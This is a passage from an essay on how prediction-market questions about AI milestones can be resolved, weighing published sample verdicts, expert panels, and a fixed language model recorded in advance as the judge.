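Question writers could publish verdicts on sample cases before anyone makes a forecast. Steptoe recommends testing contracts against situations such as surprise appearances and partial participation, and Astral Codex Ten discusses having language models write pages of edge cases. For the robotics clause, the question writer could rule on the crooked wing, the borrowed screwdriver and the robot that has practised on the same kit. Christiano did something similar for the Olympiad market, and it worked well.

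Writing sample verdicts is also a way of choosing a meaning, but people can read them before they bet. They can prevent disputes over large sums. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that went into dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace. One sentence on whether interim agreements counted could have prevented the dispute.

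The main objection is that examples also need interpretation. Hart noted that when courts teach a rule through past cases, a later court can always look for a relevant difference, and nobody can list all the differences beforehand. If the author accepts a slightly crooked wing and rejects a borrowed screwdriver, it is still unclear whether to accept a robot that asks a person to hold the wing straight while the glue dries.

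Expert panels would help most with words like "well-designed". Soames defends the vague word "neglect" partly because judges and social workers who know the details of a case can often recognise neglect, even though nobody could write a practical checklist for it. Experts on Turing tests could probably recognise a badly designed test in the same way. But the people who know the most about AI often work for the companies whose systems they would judge, and even experts can't find the right answer in a truly borderline case, because there isn't one.

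Hall proposes using a language model as the judge. A contract's creator would choose a specific model version, write the exact prompt, and record both on a blockchain so that nobody could change them. Traders could inspect both before betting. The model would hold no tokens, and nobody could bribe it. Hall argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". He accepts that it might misread an article or invent a fact, and that people might plant false stories in the sources it consults.

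This argument is close to an argument for scorer's discretion. If the contract pays out on whatever the model answers, the model can't be wrong, and traders have good reason to study the model instead of the event. If the contract pays out on the event and the model is only the official scorer, the model can be wrong, and a predictable mistake is still a mistake. The contract would need to specify whether it pays out on the model's answer or on the event.

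One advantage of a fixed model over a committee is that anyone with access to it could try it on hundreds of imagined cases before betting, at almost no cost. If it always gave the same answer to the same input, it would resemble a precisification, since it would give a verdict on every case that somebody could describe. But two accurate descriptions of the same crooked wing might get different verdicts. Repeated runs can also differ, as they did in the test of automated resolution.

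For questions about AGI, the main objection to choosing a model as the judge in advance is practical. A model chosen in 2026 might have to judge a system built in 2040, and companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A model with public weights could remain available if somebody kept a copy. It would still have to judge a kind of system that didn't exist when it was trained, and its developer might be competing to build that system.
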